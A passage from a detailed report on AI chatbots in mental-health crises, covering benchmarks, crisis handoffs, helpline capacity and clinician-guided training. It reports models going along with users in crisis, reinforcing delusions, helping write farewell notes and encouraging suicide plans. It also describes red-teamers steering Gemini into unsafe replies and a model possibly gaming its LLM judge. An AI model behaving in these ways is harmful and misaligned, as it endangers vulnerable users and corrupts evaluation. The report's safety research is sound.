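A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The panel's average κ with each clinician was 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. The panel isn't necessarily more expert than the clinicians, since taking the majority of three judgments reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. Choosing the best of 455 panels could also have inflated the result, but κ fell only to 0.726 on conversations held back to test the choice.

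Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can be low even when raters usually agree, if almost every answer is the same. The clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the disclaimer criteria, but their κ was only 0.27. Replies met those criteria about 5% of the time. Two people who each said "met" at random 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% of the criteria (0.95² + 0.05²), only slightly less than the clinicians did.

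The clinicians disagreed more seriously about whether a reply recognized distress, giving the same verdict only 75.1% of the time. The instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it. For example, "Please call 988 now, and go and wake your roommate" clearly responds to a suicidal crisis without mentioning suicide, so clinicians might disagree about whether it counts as recognition.

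Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's models took the top three places, so the results could reflect favoritism. However, removing the Meta judge did not lower Meta's scores more than would be expected for any model. A second panel of different judges, none from Meta, ranked the same five models highest in the same order. This panel was stricter and gave the median model 66.6%, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

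The ranking also rewards long replies. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, while the median across the models was 320. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. That adjustment is probably too harsh, since a lifeline number and a safety plan add length. But a person who intends to die tonight may not read 747 words, and the rubric doesn't penalize a reply for putting the lifeline number in the sixth paragraph.

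Agreement on each criterion also doesn't prove that the total score measures a good reply. Replies the clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and replies they said they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies to send (κ ≈ 0.05).

### Newer models and farewell notes

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from an August 2026 evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 variants of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026 and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations averaged about 20 messages each. Automated judges scored 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define and check.

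The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support significantly more often than the older ones. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often, in about 2% to 36% of conversations depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, because the companies had withdrawn them from their consumer apps. Those apps may have had other safeguards, so their users may have received different replies.

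Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* reports that most models were too willing to help even when they should have noticed the user was in distress. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said models are poor at spotting this distress and complete the task anyway.

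Refusing every request for a goodbye letter or suicide note would hurt people who ask for other reasons. A woman in hospice may want help writing letters for her grandchildren to open after she dies, and a novelist may need a suicide note for a character. If a man who has spent an hour describing his debts and his loneliness asks for a letter telling his family not to blame themselves, the AI should ask whether he is thinking of suicide before it writes anything. If he says yes, it should put the letter aside and help him reach a human.

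Adding a helpline number doesn't make it safe to fulfill a harmful request. Axios reported that models increasingly mixed helpful and harmful content in the same reply, so a model might urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note they asked for. Older models more often supplied harmful material without expressing concern. The mixed replies are an improvement, but a test that only checked for a helpline number would wrongly pass them.

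Transluce also compared consumer apps with the developers' interface that most researchers use. Apart from showing resource banners, the apps were not generally safer. Tests through the developers' interface are therefore more informative about ordinary use than they might seem. Any extra protection in the apps depends largely on the banners, which proved unreliable in ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access under legal agreements, and Transluce published the template for those agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymized patterns from real conversations to make the invented users more realistic. But many of those users were designed to be difficult cases, so the rates don't show how often real people receive such replies.

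### Plain statements and hints

Models handle plain disclosures better than hints. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes a benchmark from the company mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide. Trained psychologists held these conversations, each 10 to 15 turns long, with six major models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

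Most of the models did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but almost all struggled with subtler signs. They did even worse in a separate test on eating disorders, where a user might present severe restriction as discipline or fitness. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that models tend to agree with users in an effort to be helpful. This is dangerous when the user's goal would harm them.

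AI companies pay mpathic to improve how their models handle these conversations, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems it can fix. But *Between Help and Harm* found the same weakness with different models and a different method, which makes the result more credible. It's also the weakness that matters most for someone like the man with the job application, whose only warning sign at first was a remark about his family.

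However, models don't always reply better when the danger is more obvious. In DistressBench, average scores by stage ranged only from 70.0% when the user was planning suicide or self-harm to 71.9% when the user was already acting on it, even though the most urgent conversations needed the best replies.

### Do replies get worse as the conversation goes on?

Several studies suggest that chatbots respond less well as conversations get longer. A 2025 test by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology, found that chatbots often gave appropriate scripted replies in short exchanges. In longer conversations like those teenagers have, "performance degraded dramatically," according to the report quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. Schlosser told Axios that the quality of advice tends to fall in extended conversations.

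Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that simulated 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a user might want from the conversation. Risk built up gradually over several turns, and newer models generally did better than older ones.

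The models in DistressBench averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations. The longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding rubrics, so the difference doesn't prove that replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Some of the difference may also come from grading only the last reply. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the recognition-action sample, the model had suggested a route to human help earlier and didn't repeat it at the end. A user can scroll up to find a number, though someone in a worsening crisis may need to see it again.

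Rein and colleagues had clinicians rate every reply for safety to try to measure directly whether replies got worse over a conversation. The clinicians' ratings agreed barely better than chance (κ ≈ 0.03), so the team discarded them. A better experiment would place the same disclosure at the start of one conversation and after 30 ordinary messages in another, then compare the replies.

Very long conversations are a greater concern. Rein and colleagues also asked trained testers to spend about 40 exchanges per conversation trying to lead one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, into unsafe behavior. They succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations, most often by getting it to go along with the user during a crisis. Unlike these testers, most people in distress are not trying to make the model fail. But Sophie Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages, far longer than any of these tests.

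### Companion apps and mental-health apps

A chatbot designed for emotional support isn't necessarily safer in a crisis than a general one. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes an August 2025 study in which researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 publicly available chatbots, 24 intended for mental health care and five for general use. None met the full standard for an adequate reply, and 14 failed even a more lenient one. The products have probably changed since then.

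Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, did especially badly in a newer test. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The six invented users included teenagers, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each had two versions, one with passive suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. An LLM judge marked harmful behaviors, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless or taking the place of professional care.

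| System | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviors marked |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Character.AI's "Therapist" had the worst result, even though its name might lead users to expect the most competent help. The companion apps showed some warmth, listening without judgment about 60% as often as the general models when users had suicidal thoughts but no plan. But they referred users for crisis help only 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general models.

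The difference grew when the user had a plan. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became safer, with GPT-5.5's rate in the table falling from 23.3% to 10.0%. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful behaviors per conversation. The companion apps also became more likely to encourage the plan or help with it.

A general model can be just as dangerous. Grok 4.3 fully recognized the user's risk in 85% of conversations, yet its rate of repeated harmful behavior rose from 65% when users had passive thoughts to 100% when they had a plan. Among the general models, recognizing the risk was only weakly related to avoiding harm (a correlation of −0.165). In DistressBench, too, models that noticed a crisis did not always respond well.

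These figures depend heavily on a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors, but their review doesn't show that the judge applied the definitions correctly. The judge may also have marked more harm in the planning conversations because danger was easier to see there. Favoritism toward OpenAI can't easily explain the main result, since Anthropic's model scored best. All six users were written for Singapore, and some used local forms of English that the models may handle less well.

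Even Claude Sonnet 5 was marked for at least one harmful behavior in 46.7% of conversations. Most of these behaviors were isolated, and the table's stricter measure better shows how the products differ. People who use companion apps are more likely to need a handoff but less likely to be offered one.

### Why the rankings disagree

Claude Sonnet 5 was the safest system in the companion-app study but scored 68.0% in DistressBench, below the median. Both results can be right because Liao and colleagues mainly counted harmful behaviors, while Rein and colleagues gave credit for each useful action. A brief, cautious reply would do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

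The man with the job application could have received this answer: "I'm so sorry you're thinking about suicide. You deserve support. Please call or text 988, or talk to someone you trust." Four studies have different criteria for judging such an answer.

| Study | What it looks for | Likely result for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Harmful behavior | Good, since it contains none |
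| Rein and colleagues | Each action that a clinician listed | Mixed: it gives a resource but no steps to calm him |
| Sentio | Five parts of a minimal crisis response | Four of the five |
| Judd and colleagues | Whether the model follows clinical guidelines for communication | Poor on inviting him to keep talking |

Sentio's 2025 study *Original Research* tested six models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok 3, with 180 very high-risk prompts. Four clinicians checked the replies for the five parts: acknowledgment of the risk, empathy, encouragement to seek help, a specific resource, and an invitation to continue the conversation. The sample reply lacks only the invitation.

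Whether he gets help could depend on that missing part. Adding a sentence such as "Would you like to stay here with me while you text them?" would keep the conversation open long enough to attempt a handoff.

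## How is a handoff carried out, and does the person reach help?

After an AI recognizes that someone needs a human, six more things have to go right, and the person can end up alone if any of them fails.

| Point in the handoff | How it can fail | How the system can catch the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The AI mentions a helpline in a long reply and the person misses it | Ask one direct question and wait for the answer |
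| Consent | The person says no, or says yes to end the discussion | Ask what worries them and offer another kind of help |
| Connection | The number doesn't work where they are, or the page goes to someone off duty | Check the person's location and the staff schedule first |
| Wait | Nobody answers before the person gives up | Stay with them and try a second human after a set time |
| Information | The person has to explain everything again | Send a short note that they have seen |
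| Follow-up | Everyone assumes that someone else called | Name one person who must confirm contact |

If each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 53% of people would get through all of them (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which began rolling out to adult ChatGPT users in May 2026, goes further than signposting because the company itself alerts someone. The user must set it up before a crisis by naming one adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can name someone else.

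If OpenAI's automated monitoring later flags something the user writes as a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief email, text or app notification. OpenAI says the message gives only the general reason, with no transcript or details of the chat, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to talk about suicide. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

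Telling the user first is honest and gives them a chance to make the call themselves. OpenAI aims to finish the human review in under an hour but doesn't report in its announcement how often it does. An hour is fast enough for many people with suicidal thoughts but too slow for someone who may act within minutes, so ChatGPT still has to urge that person to call a crisis line or emergency services.

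The short message protects the user's privacy, but a contact who receives it can't tell whether to phone after work or drive over now. OpenAI could let users decide in advance how much their contact may learn. The announcement also doesn't mention any way to check that the contact has read the message, and a user can name only one person, who may be asleep.

Few people may know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter looked for it four months after its launch. She, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt about it, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either. When they asked ChatGPT about it by voice, it first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone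 who is typing about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many users have a contact or how many alerts led to a conversation.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose nonprofit runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that members had asked in focus groups for a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, thinks people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would ideally offer all users that option before any emergency. OpenAI could do so when people create an account, much as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact.

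### Alerts to parents, and what other companies do

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier feature for teenagers. If a parent has linked their account to their child's, OpenAI can alert the parent to signs of acute distress. The teenager doesn't choose who receives the alert. According to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), some young people avoid in-person mental health care because they fear that asking for help will automatically involve their caregivers. An alert could save a teenager whose parents had no idea anything was wrong, but it could also lead another to say nothing or use a different account. Explaining the alerts when the family links the accounts would at least keep the teenager from being surprised by one.

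Other large developers mostly rely on signposting, according to the policies that Saltz and Leibowicz collected in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude shows a crisis banner when a classifier detects a message about suicide or self-harm. Google's Gemini directs users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation if a message is very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Meta gives outside developers a model that can block harmful replies, but lets them decide whether to use it. xAI's Grok shares crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently, and DeepSeek's terms of use don't mention the subject.

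None of these is a warm handoff, and neither is Trusted Contact, because the contact starts with almost no information and ChatGPT doesn't introduce them. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, which would be much closer to a warm handoff.

### Getting someone to accept help

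Giving someone a hotline number helps only if they use it. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms automatically show them.

The best-known experiment took place on Koko, an anonymous app where people helped each other reframe stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) covers 1,580 users whose posts Koko's software and moderators had classified as signs of a crisis. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. Half then went back to the app as usual, while Koko asked the other half how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely".

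The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not seeking help. They most often chose "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police involved (42.5%), and having thoughts that were too intense (30.7%). Each choice brought up two or three sentences that acknowledged the concern and corrected any misunderstanding. People who didn't want the police involved, for example, learned that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

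Koko asked everyone several hours later whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group that received the extra questions had done so, compared with 39.8% of the other group. But only 41% replied, and people who had used a service may have been more willing to say so. If nobody who stayed silent had used one, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%:

people asked per extra user of a crisis service = 1 ÷ (0.205 − 0.161) ≈ 23

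That is a small but useful gain from a few automated messages. But the result relies on people's own reports, and one of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

A Dutch trial found no such gain. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people who had taken the national helpline's online test for suicidal thoughts. All had severe thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. Each chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counselor. One group then read a message addressing that reason, with quotes from counselors and a person who had sought help, while the other read general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given general advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tailored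 message did make people rate themselves as slightly more likely to get in touch later.

The two trials measured different outcomes, a click in one and a later report in the other, and their control groups also differed. In the Dutch trial, the control group had to say what was holding them back, and everyone finished by choosing between an "exit" button and a "helpline" button. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about a third of each group clicked, even though the people most likely to get in touch had been left out. Perhaps asking people what is holding them back and showing them a button matters more than the wording of the message, though study volunteers may also be unusually cooperative.

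The Dutch participants' most common reason, chosen by about 27%, was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko had deliberately left a similar reason off its menu because it couldn't tell whether the person was wrong and didn't want to seem dismissive. A clinical AI can handle this better than a menu by saying that people don't have to be in an emergency to contact a crisis line, and then asking what would make things serious enough.

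Neither trial tested a handoff to a human who was already present. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial that comes closer but has no results yet. Among young people with suicidal thoughts or behavior, it will compare help from a professional over social media with a list of resources alone.

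### Who answers the crisis line, and how quickly?

In the United States, most AI referrals for suicidal thoughts lead to the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centers. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025. Over that period, monthly calls rose by about 87% and texts by about 260%.

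The lifeline answers a far larger share of its chats than it did in 2020. In May 2024 it answered 88% of calls, 83% of chats and 97% of texts, ABC News reported. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that answer rates for calls and texts and the average wait for calls held steady in fiscal year 2025, but waits for texts and chats varied widely. Some states have improved a great deal. In-state centers answered 68% of Alabama's calls in July 2022 and 93% in June 2026, while the average wait fell from 46 seconds to 17, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026).

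Some people get worse service than these averages. If a local center doesn't answer a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, 988 passes the person to a national backup center. The backup centers work only in English, so Spanish speakers have no backup and no limit on their wait. As of March 2026, 988 also sent texts to counselors in the state that matched the phone's area code. A student who kept her Texas number when she moved to Ohio would reach a counselor in Texas, who might know nothing about services near her. 988 plans to fix this routing problem by April 2027. It closed its specialized service for LGBTQ+ youth in July 2025. Congress has since restored the funding, but the service had not reopened by March 2026.

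An AI can make the wait easier by explaining that a reply to a text may take several minutes, suggesting a call if the person is able to talk, and keeping them company until a counselor replies. It should also warn them that the line may transfer them to another center, so they don't take the delay as a rejection and hang up.

Better AI referrals could create more demand than the 988 lifeline can meet. GAO's figures for July 2025 add up to about 673,000 contacts, or 152,000 a week. As estimated in the first section, 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week might show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them lived in the United States and contacted 988 once, that would be 180,000 contacts a week, more than the lifeline's entire weekly load in July. Some of those people already contact 988, so not all of these contacts would be new. But companies that send people to a public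 helpline should probably tell the helpline how many people to expect and help pay for the counselors.

### Does talking to a crisis line help?

Researchers can't ethically leave a random half of suicidal callers unanswered, so the evidence comes from weaker comparisons. Gould and colleagues (2013) had observers listen to 1,507 calls to the US lifeline while its centers introduced a course in suicide intervention. The observers more often judged callers to be less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call if the counselor had taken the course. This shows that a counselor's skill can matter during a call, but it doesn't show how callers felt a week later.

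The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a follow-up of 376 callers to the same lifeline. Of the suicidal or crisis callers whom counselors had referred to mental health care, 44% used it, so more than half had spoken to a human but didn't get the care they were referred to. Callers who had insurance or were already in treatment were more likely to use the care.

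Chat services have even less follow-up data. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, a study of the German-language service krisenchat, found that suicidal users were highly satisfied and wrote at all hours, but it could not determine how many later got professional help. A clinical AI should continue the handoff after a call to a crisis line by asking the next day whether the person got through and helping them arrange any appointment the counselor suggested.

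### When the clinician makes the call

A provider can remove the hardest step for patients by contacting them first. Spring Health, which employers pay to provide mental health care, does this after a questionnaire rather than a chatbot conversation. If someone reports any thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, the system asks questions from the Columbia scale. If the answers indicate suicidal thoughts, the system alerts a team of licensed clinicians that works around the clock. The clinicians phone, leave voicemail and email, starting with anyone who has reported intent, a plan or suicidal behavior.

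Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings*, followed 6,131 people whom the system had flagged. Despite repeated attempts, the outreach team reached only 49% of them within 24 hours. It reached 71% of those at immediate risk, but about 550 people in that group had no contact on the first day.

| Outcome over six months | Reached within 24 hours | Not reached |
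|---|---|---|
| Stayed in care early on (at least three sessions in 90 days) | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| System flagged suicidal thoughts again | 17.0% | 22.6% |

The percentages are statistically adjusted estimates. People the team reached also had their first appointment 33% sooner, about a week earlier on average.

People who answer the phone may already be more ready for treatment than people who ignore it. The researchers adjusted for how optimistic people were about treatment and how serious their thoughts were, but they couldn't rule this out. All of the researchers worked for Spring Health. The study gives good reason to try calling people, but weaker evidence of how much the calls help. The speed of the first appointment may also matter as much as the call. The company could offer one within two days, which few public clinics can do.

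Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, used both signposting and human monitoring in its 2025 trial. The trial compared 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who had access to the app with 104 who did not. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Researchers also read the conversations, and the study team was ready to intervene immediately.

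*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate chatbot replies, such as medical advice, another 13 times. That is about one safety intervention for every seven participants. At that rate, an app with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 over the same period. The trial's good results were for a chatbot monitored by staff, so a company that released it without that monitoring couldn't rely on them.

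### When the person says no

How the AI should respond to a refusal depends on the conversation. The woman with the biopsy report may not want to talk to a night nurse, and the AI should accept that and keep the Monday call. The son may not want to talk to a palliative care doctor tonight, but the doctors will still need to hear from him before the decision. The man with the job application may be in danger, so the AI should ask him another question if he refuses.

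The reasons that people gave in the Koko and Dutch trials suggest different offers.

| What he might say | What the AI can offer |
|---|---|
| "I just want to chat." | A crisis line that he can text, while the AI stays until someone replies |
| "They'll send the police." | An honest account of when the line does this, without promising that it won't |
| "It's not that bad." | A call that doesn't require an emergency, or an appointment this week |
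| "I don't trust professionals." | A friend, or a support line staffed by people who have been suicidal themselves |
| "I can't phone anyone." | A web chat, or a message to someone nearby |

If he still refuses, the AI should tell him the offer is still open, agree on when it will ask again, and keep the number where he can find it. It should do the same if he insists he was never in danger. Some Koko users told the app it had misclassified them, yet 41% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. When someone may act tonight, a clinician has to decide whether to override the refusal.

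### When nobody answers, or the wrong person would

A hospital's tool may page a clinician who is busy with another emergency, so it needs a rule like the lifeline's for trying someone else after a set time. For a patient in immediate danger, the tool could page a second clinician after two minutes and meanwhile help the patient call a crisis line or emergency services. It should tell the patient what it is doing and that nobody has answered yet. If the son can't reach a doctor before tomorrow's deadline, the tool can ask the ward to postpone the decision.

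A helpline number is useless in the wrong country. ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to an international directory elsewhere. But a person may not be in the country their account or internet connection indicates. An American student on exchange in Spain needs a Spanish number, and a VPN can make someone in Leeds appear to be in Chicago. The AI should ask, "What country are you in right now?" If it isn't sure a number works there, it should say so and give the local emergency number as well.

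The most dangerous mistake is to alert someone who is harming the person. For example, a woman may have named her husband as her trusted contact before he became violent. The alert he receives contains no details, but he still learns from it that she has been confiding in ChatGPT. Before anyone alerts him, the AI should ask her whether it is safe for him to know, and the reviewers should look for signs of abuse in the conversation. If she says it isn't safe, the reviewers should not send the alert, and the AI should help her reach a crisis line or a domestic violence service.

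Parental alerts are riskier because the child hasn't chosen the recipient. If a 15-year-old writes that her father hits her and that she wants to die, alerting him could make both dangers worse. She needs help from another adult, such as a school counselor, or from child protection services. The people who review these alerts should be able to withhold one and send for other help instead.

### What the human needs to know

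The person taking over needs a note they can read in under a minute. It should include what they have to do and by when, the patient's most important words verbatim, what the AI has already told the patient, and what the AI doesn't know. The AI should show the patient the note and ask permission to send it, unless the delay would be dangerous. A general chatbot can't send a note to a crisis line, but it can draft one for the user to paste into their first text, so that they don't have to explain their situation again from scratch.

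For the woman with the biopsy report, the hospital's tool could write:

> For the surgeon: please phone this patient at 8:30 on Monday. She is 58 and read her biopsy report in the portal on Friday evening, before anyone had called. She asked, "So I have cancer?" The AI told her that the report shows cancer in the sample but not whether it has spread. It gave no survival figures, and she doesn't want any yet. Her sister is staying with her. She reports no urgent symptoms. She has agreed to share this note and has a list of questions. If you can't call at 8:30, please send her a new time.

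For the son, the note should keep his evidence separate from his doubts about it:

> For the palliative care doctor: please speak to the patient's son, who is the surrogate, before tomorrow's meeting. The patient once said he would "never" want to depend on machines, but he was talking about other people, and the son isn't sure it applies. The son's sister thinks their father would want to continue. The son doesn't know of an advance directive, so please check the record. He most wants to know how likely his father is to breathe or speak on his own again. The AI gave no prognosis or recommendation. The son has agreed to share this note but has not made a decision.

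For the student who plans to kill herself tonight, the first line has to be enough to act on:

> URGENT: call this student now, on the number below. She says she will kill herself tonight and has what she needs in her room. She is alone in room 214, North Hall. She says she has not hurt herself. The AI has asked her to go to her friend in room 216, but she has not said whether she will. The AI does not know whether she has attempted suicide before or has been drinking. She knows that the AI has paged you. Her last message came at 11:42 p.m., and the AI is still talking to her. Please confirm when you have reached her. If you don't confirm within two minutes, the AI will page the second clinician.

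## How can escalation judgment be trained?

To train a model to hand over at the right moment, someone must first write down the right reply. Clinicians usually do this, and they often disagree.

### Who decides what a good reply is

In October 2025, OpenAI described how it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to handle sensitive conversations. The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the behavior it wants and doesn't want, and asked outside experts to review them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors also helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's for safety. OpenAI then used the guides to teach the model and to grade it.

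OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version with the October 3 update. Automated graders found large gains on three sets of deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject of the test | Replies that met OpenAI's criteria in August | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 50% | 97% |

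In the suicide test, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 60%. OpenAI estimated a similar drop of 65% in real conversations. Clinicians also found 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm than with GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote the criteria, trained the model to meet them and then graded it against them, so the 91% result shows only that the model usually follows OpenAI's guide. It can't show that the guide is right or that anyone reached help. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and chose difficult conversations for the test.

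The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of verdicts, but some of that agreement could be chance. If each clinician approved 80% of replies, two of them would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and 77% agreement would give a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.28. If each approved half the replies, the same 77% would give a κ of 0.54. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't give the approval rates in its announcement.

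### When clinicians disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. The psychiatrists first practiced with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, but their intraclass correlation still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where values below 0.40 count as poor. This measure estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal thoughts than about almost anything else, and least about replies concerning attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

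Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The third looked for cultural context and wanted the AI to state that it was not a professional. On the factor that covered such statements, the third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the first gave a 4 out of 5. Averaging those scores gives 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

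Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is. The correlation, like κ, can also be low simply because most replies are about equally good. But the clinicians who worked on DistressBench also agreed very little on which replies they would send.

Clinicians can agree much more when the questions are narrower. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that clinicians were generally consistent when they used the VERA-MH rubric to rate the safety of simulated conversations about suicide risk. The DistressBench clinicians also agreed far more often about single criteria than about whole replies. Developers should therefore ask clinicians whether a reply included a direct question about suicide or an offer of contact with a human that night, rather than how good it was overall.

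Where people disagree about values, such as how hard to press someone who refuses help, a named clinical lead should choose a policy, explain it publicly, and have everyone who writes training material follow it. Narrow questions and more ratings won't settle these disagreements.

### Examples, ratings and rewards

The simplest method is to train the model on clinicians' replies so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialized task. With so few examples, though, one clinician's habits can have a large effect. The examples also show good replies but not what happens after a bad one, so the model gets little practice at recovering when it has misunderstood someone.

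Preference training instead has a clinician read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Comparing replies is quicker than writing them, but when clinicians disagree, their preferences can cancel out. If half prefer a reply that urges the person to call a crisis line and half prefer one that asks another question first, the reward model learns to score the two equally, and the training doesn't teach the chatbot when to use each.

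A rubric can supply the reward more directly. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, combined a rubric with practice on simulated patients. They had a small language model play the therapist in conversations of up to ten turns, while another model played a patient. An LLM judge scored each whole conversation for nine therapy skills and checked for four kinds of unsafe behavior, including failing to address a crisis. The reward was:

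reward = sum of the nine skill scores − 0.1 × number of kinds of unsafe behavior

Each skill score ran from 0 to 1. The therapist model produced four conversations for each patient profile, and training made it more likely to write replies like those in the highest-scoring conversations. The team left out two skills because human raters had agreed too little about them.

Two licensed practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. In the practitioners' ratings, the share of conversations in which the therapist model failed to address a crisis fell from 50% to 20%. In the LLM judge's ratings, it fell from 60% to 10%, perhaps because the model had learned during training to produce responses that this judge rated highly. Failures to address abuse did not change.

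When the researchers removed the penalty for unsafe behavior, the average unsafe rate scored by the judge rose from 13% to 43%, slightly worse than before any training. But the penalty was small. The judge scored each skill from 0 to 6 and then rescaled the score, so one extra point for setting an agenda added 0.17 to the reward, while missing a crisis subtracted only 0.1. In a tool for real patients, better performance on other skills, such as assigning homework, should never offset a missed crisis.

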